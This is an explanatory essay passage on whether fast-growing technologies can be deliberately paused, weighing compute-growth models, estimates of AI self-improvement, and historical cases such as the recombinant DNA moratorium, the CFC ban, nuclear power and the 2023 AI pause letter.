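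In Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 interview, Kurzweil said a later version of his chart showed computing power per dollar rising 20-quadrillion-fold between 1939 and 2023, after inflation. That is a doubling about every 19 months, or growth of 1.56x a year. He said that nobody noticed the trend for its first 40 years, and he repeated that wars had not affected it. By his account, somebody presented the first machine on the chart, a German computer, to Hitler, who saw no use for it. If the story is accurate, it is a small example of one government turning down a technology that others went on to develop.

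The economist William Nordhaus studied a longer record and disagreed about the wars. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards. If he is right, the war sped up computing, perhaps partly because governments decided to pay for electronic computers.

A pause would also be hard to see on the chart. If all progress in computing had stopped for three years in the 1950s and then resumed at the old rate, every later point would be about 3.8 times lower, on a chart that covers a factor of 20 quadrillion. Kurzweil also plotted the leading computer of each year, which leaves out any makers who had stopped.

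In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves criticised the explanation, arguing that such laws describe past behaviour and can stop holding. They also expected a "complexity brake", in which progress gets harder as scientists learn more about something like the mind. AI has since progressed much faster than they expected, which weakens their forecast but not their first point. Kurzweil himself told Bessemer that developers had enough computing power for human-level AI but not enough data, an obstacle that a chart of calculations per dollar cannot show.

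### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two simpler laws make the disagreement easier to test. Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Economists use the name more generally for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If the cost starts at c0 and halves every h years, then after t years it is

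c(t) = c0 · 2^(−t/h)

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who studied aircraft factories in the 1930s. He found that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If cumulative production grows from Q0 to Q, then the cost is

c(Q) = c0 · (Q/Q0)^(−w)

where w measures how quickly makers learn from experience. Under Moore's law costs fall as time passes. Under Wright's law they fall because people make things.

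Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions about a halt in production. Suppose a chip's cost has fallen by 20 per cent a year while cumulative production has doubled every year. If factories stop for two years, Moore's law predicts that the cost will fall to 64 per cent of its present level, while Wright's law predicts no change. Moore's law therefore fits the inevitability claim better, because under Moore's law progress continues whether or not anyone keeps producing.

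Past data rarely distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. If cumulative production doubles every d years, then Q/Q0 equals 2^(t/d), and Wright's formula becomes c0 · 2^(−wt/d). This is Moore's formula with a halving time of d/w. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used early data on 62 technologies to predict the later data. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts than Moore's law. Production of most of these technologies had grown exponentially, so the two laws made nearly the same predictions. Falling costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

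Separating the laws requires a case in which production changed for some reason other than price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) examines one such case, American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered as many aircraft and weapons as the war required, so output rose and fell with the war's needs. The paper attributes the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time. If chips behaved the same way, a halt in chip production would remove about half of the usual fall in cost. But wartime factories could draw on research from elsewhere in the economy, and a broad AI pause might stop some such research too.

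"The passage of time" also stands in for whatever else was happening, and much of that was research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, counted the researchers behind Moore's law in its original sense. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The doubling looked automatic because semiconductor companies kept hiring. If progress is proportional to research effort, a research staff of the early 1970s size would now need about 36 years for a doubling that used to take two years.

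Even so, the curve is not easy to stop. Each doubling was worth paying for, so the companies kept hiring for half a century without anyone coordinating them.

A pause that only banned large training runs would not close chip factories, which would still supply chips for inference and other uses. Chips would keep getting cheaper under either law, though more slowly under Wright's law if demand fell.

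### What would keep growing if compute or spending stopped

Developers multiply their gains from more compute by their gains from better methods. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic progress makes each FLOP worth 3x as much, then effective compute, the product of the two, grows

5 × 3 = 15x a year

If a pause held the compute of the largest training runs constant, better algorithms could still increase effective compute by up to 3x a year. The increase would be smaller if researchers need more compute to find better methods, and there are good reasons to think they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. A pause that limited only final runs would not restrict those experiments. A freeze on all compute would stop the compute used for experiments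 from growing. If half of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, depended on that growth, the remaining gain would be the square root of 3, or about 1.7x a year.

If only spending stopped growing, developers would still buy chips, and each dollar would buy more computing every year. At Kurzweil's long-run rate of 1.56x a year, effective compute would grow 1.56 × 3, or 4.7x a year, provided the price of computing kept falling as before. Under Wright's law, however, constant production would make each doubling of cumulative output take longer than the last, so the price would fall more and more slowly.

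Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score on Epoch's index rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If efficiency gains count as much as growth in compute, the score's yearly rise is 6.5 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows that year.

| What stops growing | Effective compute per year | After three years | Doubling time | Index points per year |
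|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15x | 3,375x | 3.1 months | 17.6 |
| Spending | 4.7x | about 100x | 5.4 months | 10.0 |
| Compute, with research unaffected | 3x | 27x | 7.6 months | 7.1 |
| Compute, with half of algorithmic progress lost | 1.7x | 5.2x | 15 months | 3.6 |

The 17.6 points in the first row are a little above the 14 or 15 that Epoch has measured, which is close enough for such a simple calculation. Freezing compute would cut the rise in the index by about 60 per cent, but AI would still improve, so a rule based on a fixed compute threshold would need revising over time.

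The calculation assumes that better methods work equally well at any scale, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues count against that. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which new methods help only if compute grows too:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Suppose that both start at 100, so capability is 10,000. If researchers triple A while T stays at 100, the smaller of the two is still 100 and capability does not change at all. If T then rises to 300, capability jumps ninefold, to 90,000. In this model a freeze on compute eventually stops progress in capability, but unused methods pile up and create an overhang.

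The truth is probably between the two models. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit the chips they already had.

### AI that does AI research

The strongest argument that growth could escape human control is that AI may come to improve itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote the first Claude model themselves, later copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and then handed whole files to coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August, according to the programmer Simon Willison's reading of an OpenAI chart (Willison, 2026).

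Better methods produce more capable AI, which does more research and finds still better methods. The easiest discoveries come first, which works against this loop. AI developers call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they do not agree on what counts. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which means AI progress that would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same.

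Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers. If the product is greater than 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

- The return to research is how much efficiency improves when research effort grows. Efficiency has tripled each year while staff and experimental compute have also roughly tripled, so they set this at 1.
- The productivity gain is how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point on Epoch's index.
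- The response of capability to efficiency is the 6.5 points given above.

With these values, the productivity gain has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per index point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive. The estimate of the real gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The best Claude model had gained about 16 points since coding agents arrived in early 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

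With a strength of 0.6, a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency eventually leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on. Together with the original 1 per cent, these add up to 2.5 per cent, so AI's help more than doubles the original gain. But each round is smaller than the last, so progress would still slow down if people stopped adding researchers and compute. With a strength above 1, each round would be bigger than the last. METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is compatible with either case, because AI can greatly amplify progress even if it can't sustain that progress alone.

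The result depends heavily on the inputs. Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, rather than the fourfold gain the engineers reported. With those figures, the same formula puts the loop's strength at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. But if efficiency improves 10x a year, the highest estimate, the return to research is about 2.1, and the fourfold gain gives a strength of about 1.2. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the gain from each new point has probably been rising.

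Two of the paper's authors, in a research note for METR (2026), call their estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli ran many simulations with different plausible values, holding compute and human labour fixed, and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of them. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all other factors combined. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty about algorithmic progress by publishing how much compute they use to train their models.

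A loop that passes 1 may also fall back below it. Suppose training a model takes two 50-hour steps and AI can speed up only the second. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and even making it instant cuts the total only to 50. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth that stall when AI has improved everything it is good at improving. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a harvesting robot that can be very useful and still leave the higher apples to people. In METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend on compute, found only small improvements to code that people had already refined.

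Time is another limit, because developers cannot use a new model to design its successor until training has finished. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. It shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time quickly shrinks towards zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential without that. A developer who runs a million AI researchers at once also cannot expect a million times the progress, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that dividing up the work may become the main difficulty once AI researchers are plentiful.

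The measures a pause would need depend on whether the loop's strength is above or below 1. If it is below 1, holding compute and staff constant would be enough to slow AI progress. If it is above 1, progress would keep accelerating on existing chips, so a pause would also have to limit the use of AI in AI research.

### The physical inputs that AI would still need

Even a fully automated AI laboratory would depend on a supply of chips and electricity. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes improvements in software, in chip design and in chip production, each of which could feed back into AI. Software improvements need the least new hardware. AI could write better training methods using existing chips, although it would still need compute to run and to test its ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried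 to estimate from past prices whether more research labour can make up for a lack of compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

Better chip designs are useless until a factory makes the chips, and few factories can make the most advanced ones. Producing more chips takes buildings, machinery, materials, power stations and either workers or robots. Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that AI can expand at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labour cannot. If they are right, each further gain in intelligence alone will add less to output until the physical economy catches up.

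Economists disagree about how quickly AI could make the economy grow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that in standard growth models, higher output can be invested in more machines but doesn't increase the number of workers. If AI can replace workers, output can be invested in labour too, and growth keeps accelerating. They see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 per cent a year, by the end of the century. They accept that shortages of land, energy or capital might prevent this, but complain that critics who raise the objection rarely calculate how much growth such shortages would allow.

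Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI's capabilities are exploding but consider economic growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable expectation. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist gives an example of why growth could lag behind capabilities. AI might invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of clinical trials.

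Slow economic growth would in turn limit AI, because the wider economy has to pay for the chips. Companies also need sites for data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to Economist figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

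## Have fast-growing technologies been paused before?

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that no one can pause an exponentially growing technology. The technology must have stopped growing because people decided to stop it, rather than because it ran out of customers or materials. Some of the best-known pauses were in fields with no measured exponential growth, but they still show how people organise a pause and what ends it.

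### Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University and his colleagues combined the whole genome of a monkey virus with genes from a gut bacterium. In an account on the Nobel Prize website, Berg traces the first worries about the technique to that experiment and says they grew once researchers could clone DNA from almost any organism.

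In April 1974 Berg gathered seven colleagues to discuss the danger. In an open letter published in *Science* that July, they asked researchers to hold off until an international conference could assess the hazards. As *Trust in Science* explains, the request covered only two types of experiment. One put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that copies itself, and the other joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

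Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, but few groups could do the work, most depended on public grants, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results.

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to let most of the work resume under safeguards. Their main principle, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed the rules over the next few years as experiments went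 ahead without harm.

Even this short pause had opponents. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier meeting that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer, and that scientists should accept some risk. Commercial interest was also growing. Stanford sought a patent on the method during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976. If Berg had written his letter five years later, he would also have had to persuade investors.

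In 2014 the US government used its control of grants more directly, to pause some gain-of-function research. This research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

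The pause on federal funding for gain-of-function research initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government began requiring an expert review before funding such work. Officials could check compliance easily because researchers had to describe their plans to get money, but the pause did not cover private or foreign laboratories because it applied only to federal funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

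Neither case refutes the inevitability claim. Gain-of-function research consisted of a few dozen projects, and recombinant DNA was too new in 1974 to have a growth record. Rapid growth came later, and GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, has doubled in size roughly every 18 months since 1982. The 1974 moratorium did not prevent that growth, but it gave Berg and his colleagues the time to agree on safety rules, which was all they had wanted from it.

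### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, are a better test because their production grew exponentially and was well measured. Reported output of the two main kinds grew more than fivefold between 1960 and 1974, doubling about every six years.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Many consumers stopped buying aerosol sprays that contained them, and the United States and a few other countries banned most of these sprays in the late 1970s. CFC output had fallen by about a fifth by 1980, but it then rose as other uses grew and was back near its 1974 level by 1987.

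British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It first required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs. Governments soon strengthened it to require a complete phase-out, with a few exemptions, by 1996 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Members report their production and trade every year and may not trade in CFCs with non-members, and richer countries help poorer ones pay for the change.

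Scientists can also check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. They used further measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable and their production had once grown exponentially, yet governments ended it almost everywhere under the Montreal Protocol. The exponential growth had stopped 13 years before the treaty, which is a fair objection to using CFCs as evidence against the inevitability claim. But it stopped largely because scientists' warning about the ozone layer turned consumers and a few governments against spray cans.

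The prospect of a ban on CFCs helped to create the substitutes that made the ban affordable. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s because it saw no market for more expensive chemicals, and it resumed the search when new regulation became likely. This partly answers another reply open to the defender, that giving up CFCs was cheap because they brought DuPont only about 2 per cent of its revenue and it could sell substitutes instead.

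### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear power grew faster than CFCs. Global capacity rose from less than 1 gigawatt in 1960 to 100 gigawatts in the late 1970s, according to Energy Monitor. *Nuclear power beyond Chernobyl* (Juhn and Kupitz, 1996) gives growth rates for global nuclear electricity generation, which can be used to calculate doubling times.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
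| 1970 to 1980 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1980 to 1985 | 15.2% | 4.9 years |
| 1985 to 1990 | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 1990 to 1994 | 2.8% | 25 years |

In the mid-1980s the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, expected the world to have about 370 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1990 if growth continued. At the end of 1995 the world had only 343. Capacity was 370 gigawatts at the end of 2006, according to *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (2007), and 376 in June 2025, according to the trade publication OGN.

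Some of this slowdown was unavoidable. If nuclear generation had kept growing by 24 per cent a year after 1980, by 1994 it would have exceeded the world's total electricity production. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly in many countries. Juhn and Kupitz add that a plant takes five to eight years to build, so the 1986 Chernobyl disaster can explain little of the slowdown in the years just after it.

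Nuclear power levelled off at about 16 per cent of the world's electricity, and a lack of demand does not explain why. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Its neighbours had access to the same technology, and some chose to stop.

AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares how Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011. Germany had started no new plants since 1982, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011 it decided to close the ones it had. Closing half of them added about $3.4 billion a year in operating and climate costs and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air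 pollution. It saved about $0.2 billion a year by reducing waste and the risk of accidents.

The United States never decided to stop building nuclear reactors, but orders for new ones had fallen to zero by 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023). New plants had become 102 per cent more expensive each time total capacity doubled, whereas Wright's law predicts falling costs. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts mainly blames increasingly strict safety rules, which regulators sometimes changed while a plant was under construction. Its study does not settle whether opponents of nuclear power intended this result. High interest rates also made expensive projects harder to finance, so the American case is weaker evidence of a deliberate stop than the Italian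 one.

Compliance was easy to check, because a power station is too large to hide and cannot operate without a licence. But these were national decisions, and other countries kept building. Over the past 20 years, 100 reactors have started up worldwide and 107 have closed, according to Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor startups and retirements, 1951-2024*.

American policy has since shifted to expanding nuclear power again. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes four orders that Trump signed in May 2025 to quadruple nuclear generation within 25 years, as AI increases demand for electricity. Even meeting that target would require growth of under 6 per cent a year, about a quarter of the rate in the 1970s.

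### Germline editing and supersonic flight

Human germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that descendants can inherit. In 2015, soon after the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it practical, a group of scientists that again included Berg urged researchers not to use it to make babies. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The restraint has mostly held without a global treaty, although in 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop the technique. For most of this period, little money was at stake and there was no exponential growth to interrupt.

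Airliner speeds come closer to a growth curve. They rose from about 330 kilometres an hour in the mid-1930s to about 2,150 on Concorde in 1976, roughly doubling every 15 years. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner. In 1973 the government banned civil supersonic flight over land, largely because of the noise, which also made any breach easy to detect. Britain and France flew Concorde until 2003, but high fuel costs and the few routes available made it a poor business. The ban made a difference, but Concorde might well have failed without it. Airliners today fly about as fast as they did in 1960. Trump ordered an end to the American ban in 2025.

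### How much faster is AI?

CFCs and nuclear power had the clearest exponential growth of these cases. They show that a government can stop a technology that is growing exponentially, so the inevitability claim is false as a general law. It could still be true of technologies that grow much faster. CFC output took about six years to double and nuclear generation about three, while the compute used in the largest AI training runs doubles in about six months or less.

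The difference matters because restraint takes time to organise. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and in that time CFC output fell and then recovered. A quantity that doubles every six months would become 67 million times larger in 13 years. Berg and his colleagues began their moratorium about a year after scientists first formally raised the danger, but they only had to persuade a small profession. To pause AI, governments would probably need an agreement on the scale of the Montreal Protocol, and they would have to reach it about as quickly as Berg's group acted.

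### The collections of Katja Grace and Matthijs Maas

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks technological restraint is far more common than people assume. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that she believes people have greatly slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and a vaccine against strep A bacteria. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed half a million people a year.

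Grace also argues that the economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She adds that people can collectively avoid a technology without a world government. Countries have mostly avoided genetically modifying people, without any explicit agreement, because almost everyone disapproves of it.

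*Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes three such cases that AI Impacts has investigated in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also gives a longer list of plausible cases, including CFCs. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.

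*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes older cases of technologies that governments and companies delayed or abandoned for various reasons. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The United States dropped plans for radiological weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft, and the Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered also ended without a bomb.

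Some of Maas's examples are open to other interpretations. He attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but petrol cars could also travel much further. He also cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but many historians describe the policy as strict control rather than a ban. In a forum comment, Maas said that his full list had about 160 candidates and that many needed much more analysis.

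Critics could object that both collections came from looking for cases of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding possible cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching written work. Such a list cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out technologies that people tried and failed to stop. But a few good cases, however they were found, are enough to refute the inevitability claim that restraint never succeeds.

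Maas thinks the bias may instead lead people to underestimate restraint. They remember weapons that were built and arms control that failed, but abandoned projects leave little trace. Historians may also conclude that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if its developers gave it up for other reasons. This is plausible but hard to test, so the lists are better evidence about how restraint works than about how likely it is.

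### Pauses that end and pauses that harden

Matthew Barnett divides moratoriums on technology into those that were quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the 2014 funding pause, and a partial halt to genetic screening that US drug regulators imposed in 2013. The second includes the bans on human cloning and germline editing, and a 1958 halt to nuclear tests that led to a treaty five years later.

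Barnett suggests three ways an indefinite ban could arise. Legislators may intend one from the start, as with human cloning. They may keep extending a temporary measure. After Fukushima, Germany announced a three-month moratorium that became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. Regulators may also tighten the rules until a legal activity becomes impractical, as he believes happened to new reactors in the United States.

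For each pause in the first group, someone was responsible for ending it. Berg's letter asked for a conference, and the 2014 pause was to last until the government had assessed the risks and adopted a new policy. Objections to cloning people, however, are largely moral, so no safety test would satisfy everyone who holds them. A pause is therefore more likely to be temporary if the people who start it say at the outset who will review it and what evidence would end it, though the review may still take longer than planned.

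### The economic value of AI

A more serious objection is that people gave up relatively little in these cases. Electricity companies could burn coal or gas instead of uranium, and airlines could keep flying slower aircraft. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace most human labour could raise economic output by several orders of magnitude, far more than any other recent invention. The closest parallels they find are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

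Britain tried to keep its lead in textile machines by banning their export and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people regularly smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers. Samuel Slater, for example, memorized the designs of the English cotton mill where he had trained, left in 1789 and helped start the American textile industry. Britain eventually repealed the bans as futile. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that limits on AI would probably be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear energy.

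The British case differs from an AI pause in that Britain kept using the machines, which showed other countries how profitable they were, and wanted to stop those countries from copying something that already existed. If all the leading AI developers paused, nobody could copy a model that none of them had trained. But researchers would still know how to train one, and a country that paused alone would be much like Britain's rivals, watching others profit from the technology.

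Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to hold back AI's economic effects for several decades, but they accept that it could delay them. Grace criticises treating a temporary pause as worthless. A two-year delay would make little difference to Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast for the century, but it could be long enough to write and test safety rules.

A technology can be valuable to society without tempting the person who decides whether to build it. Grace argues that building an AI system that would probably destroy the world makes no more sense than building a useless machine. She accepts that developers may disagree about the danger, or may expect the harm to come late enough to ignore. Many developers expect to profit, so her argument will restrain them only if better evidence changes their minds.

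The profit motive is also a reason to expect less restraint with AI than with nuclear power. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which no company can sell. It calls uncertainty about who stood to gain the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting strong temptation. AI companies can charge directly for what they build, and they can earn the money quickly. A commenter on the essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so policymakers will find it harder to support strict rules than they did with nuclear power.

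A limited pause would create less need for substitutes. If developers stopped training new frontier models, people could keep using the existing ones, as Americans kept using the nuclear reactors they had already built. Customers would lose future improvements, which matter most to the companies and governments competing for a lead.

### Conditions that successful restraint shared

No single condition was present in every case, but several recur.

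| Condition | Examples | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A precise account of what must stop | Two types of DNA experiment; a list of chemicals | Partly. Rules can set a compute threshold, but it will need revising |
| Few organisations able to do the work | DNA laboratories in 1974; CFC makers | Yes for frontier training, at present |
| Control over something they need | Research grants; reactor licences | Partly. Developers need advanced chips but raise their own money |
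| Breaches that outsiders can detect | CFCs in the air; reactors; sonic booms | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Low cost to those who stop | CFC makers; most gene-editing scientists | No |
| Public alarm | The ozone hole; Chernobyl; Fukushima | Partly, and opposition is growing |
| A stated way to end a temporary pause | The Asilomar conference | Not yet |

Detection matters most when the parties do not trust each other. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month later. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. AI data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but AI Impacts warns that a centre training an AI model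 may look much the same as one updating a search engine.

In 2022 Maas argued in Verfassungsblog that AI lacked three conditions that had helped to stop other technologies: public aversion, a long period of development without profitable products along the way, and control by a single institution. Public aversion could still develop from local opposition to data centres. American opposition to nuclear power began with local campaigns, such as the one that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and grew into a national movement.

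AI's profits are the biggest obstacle to pausing it, because they give developers a reason to resist a pause, evade it or move to a country without one. Governments could offset this with penalties, or by making rivals stop too, so that no one loses customers by complying. The CFC treaty used both approaches, but far less money was at stake.

A pause on AI might also have to work better than any of these cases did. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, and the illegal CFC producers in China delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban that stopped nine out of ten developers would reduce the danger and gain time, but it could still fail because of the tenth.

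## Has AI development itself been paused?

### The open letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute letter that Kurzweil declined to sign, is the best-known attempt to stop every leading AI developer at once. It called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to include all the key developers, and if they did not act quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

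Developers and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI, which was a lot for legislatures to do in six months. The signatories cited human cloning, germline editing, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents, but companies mostly had little money at stake in those fields.

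The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a pause on AI research in general or on systems already on the market.

Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the letter, Fortune (2023) reported a week after its publication. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The number of signatories later reached 31,810. They cited OpenAI's own statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of training compute, and said that point had come.

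No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Later in the year Britain set up the body now called the AI Security Institute to test models, not to halt them. The companies could probably have complied without losing anything, so the letter's failure is weak evidence about whether they would have kept to a pause that required a sacrifice.

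The institute has since dropped the fixed period. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

### The US government's order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm without specific details of the national security concern behind it. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer the same day and left its other models running.

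The order was an export control directive. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of these controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Anthropic presumably could not reliably do that in an evening, so it responded to an order about foreigners by suspending access for everyone.

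The suspension lasted a couple of weeks. By 31 August customers were using Fable 5 again, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions in passing.

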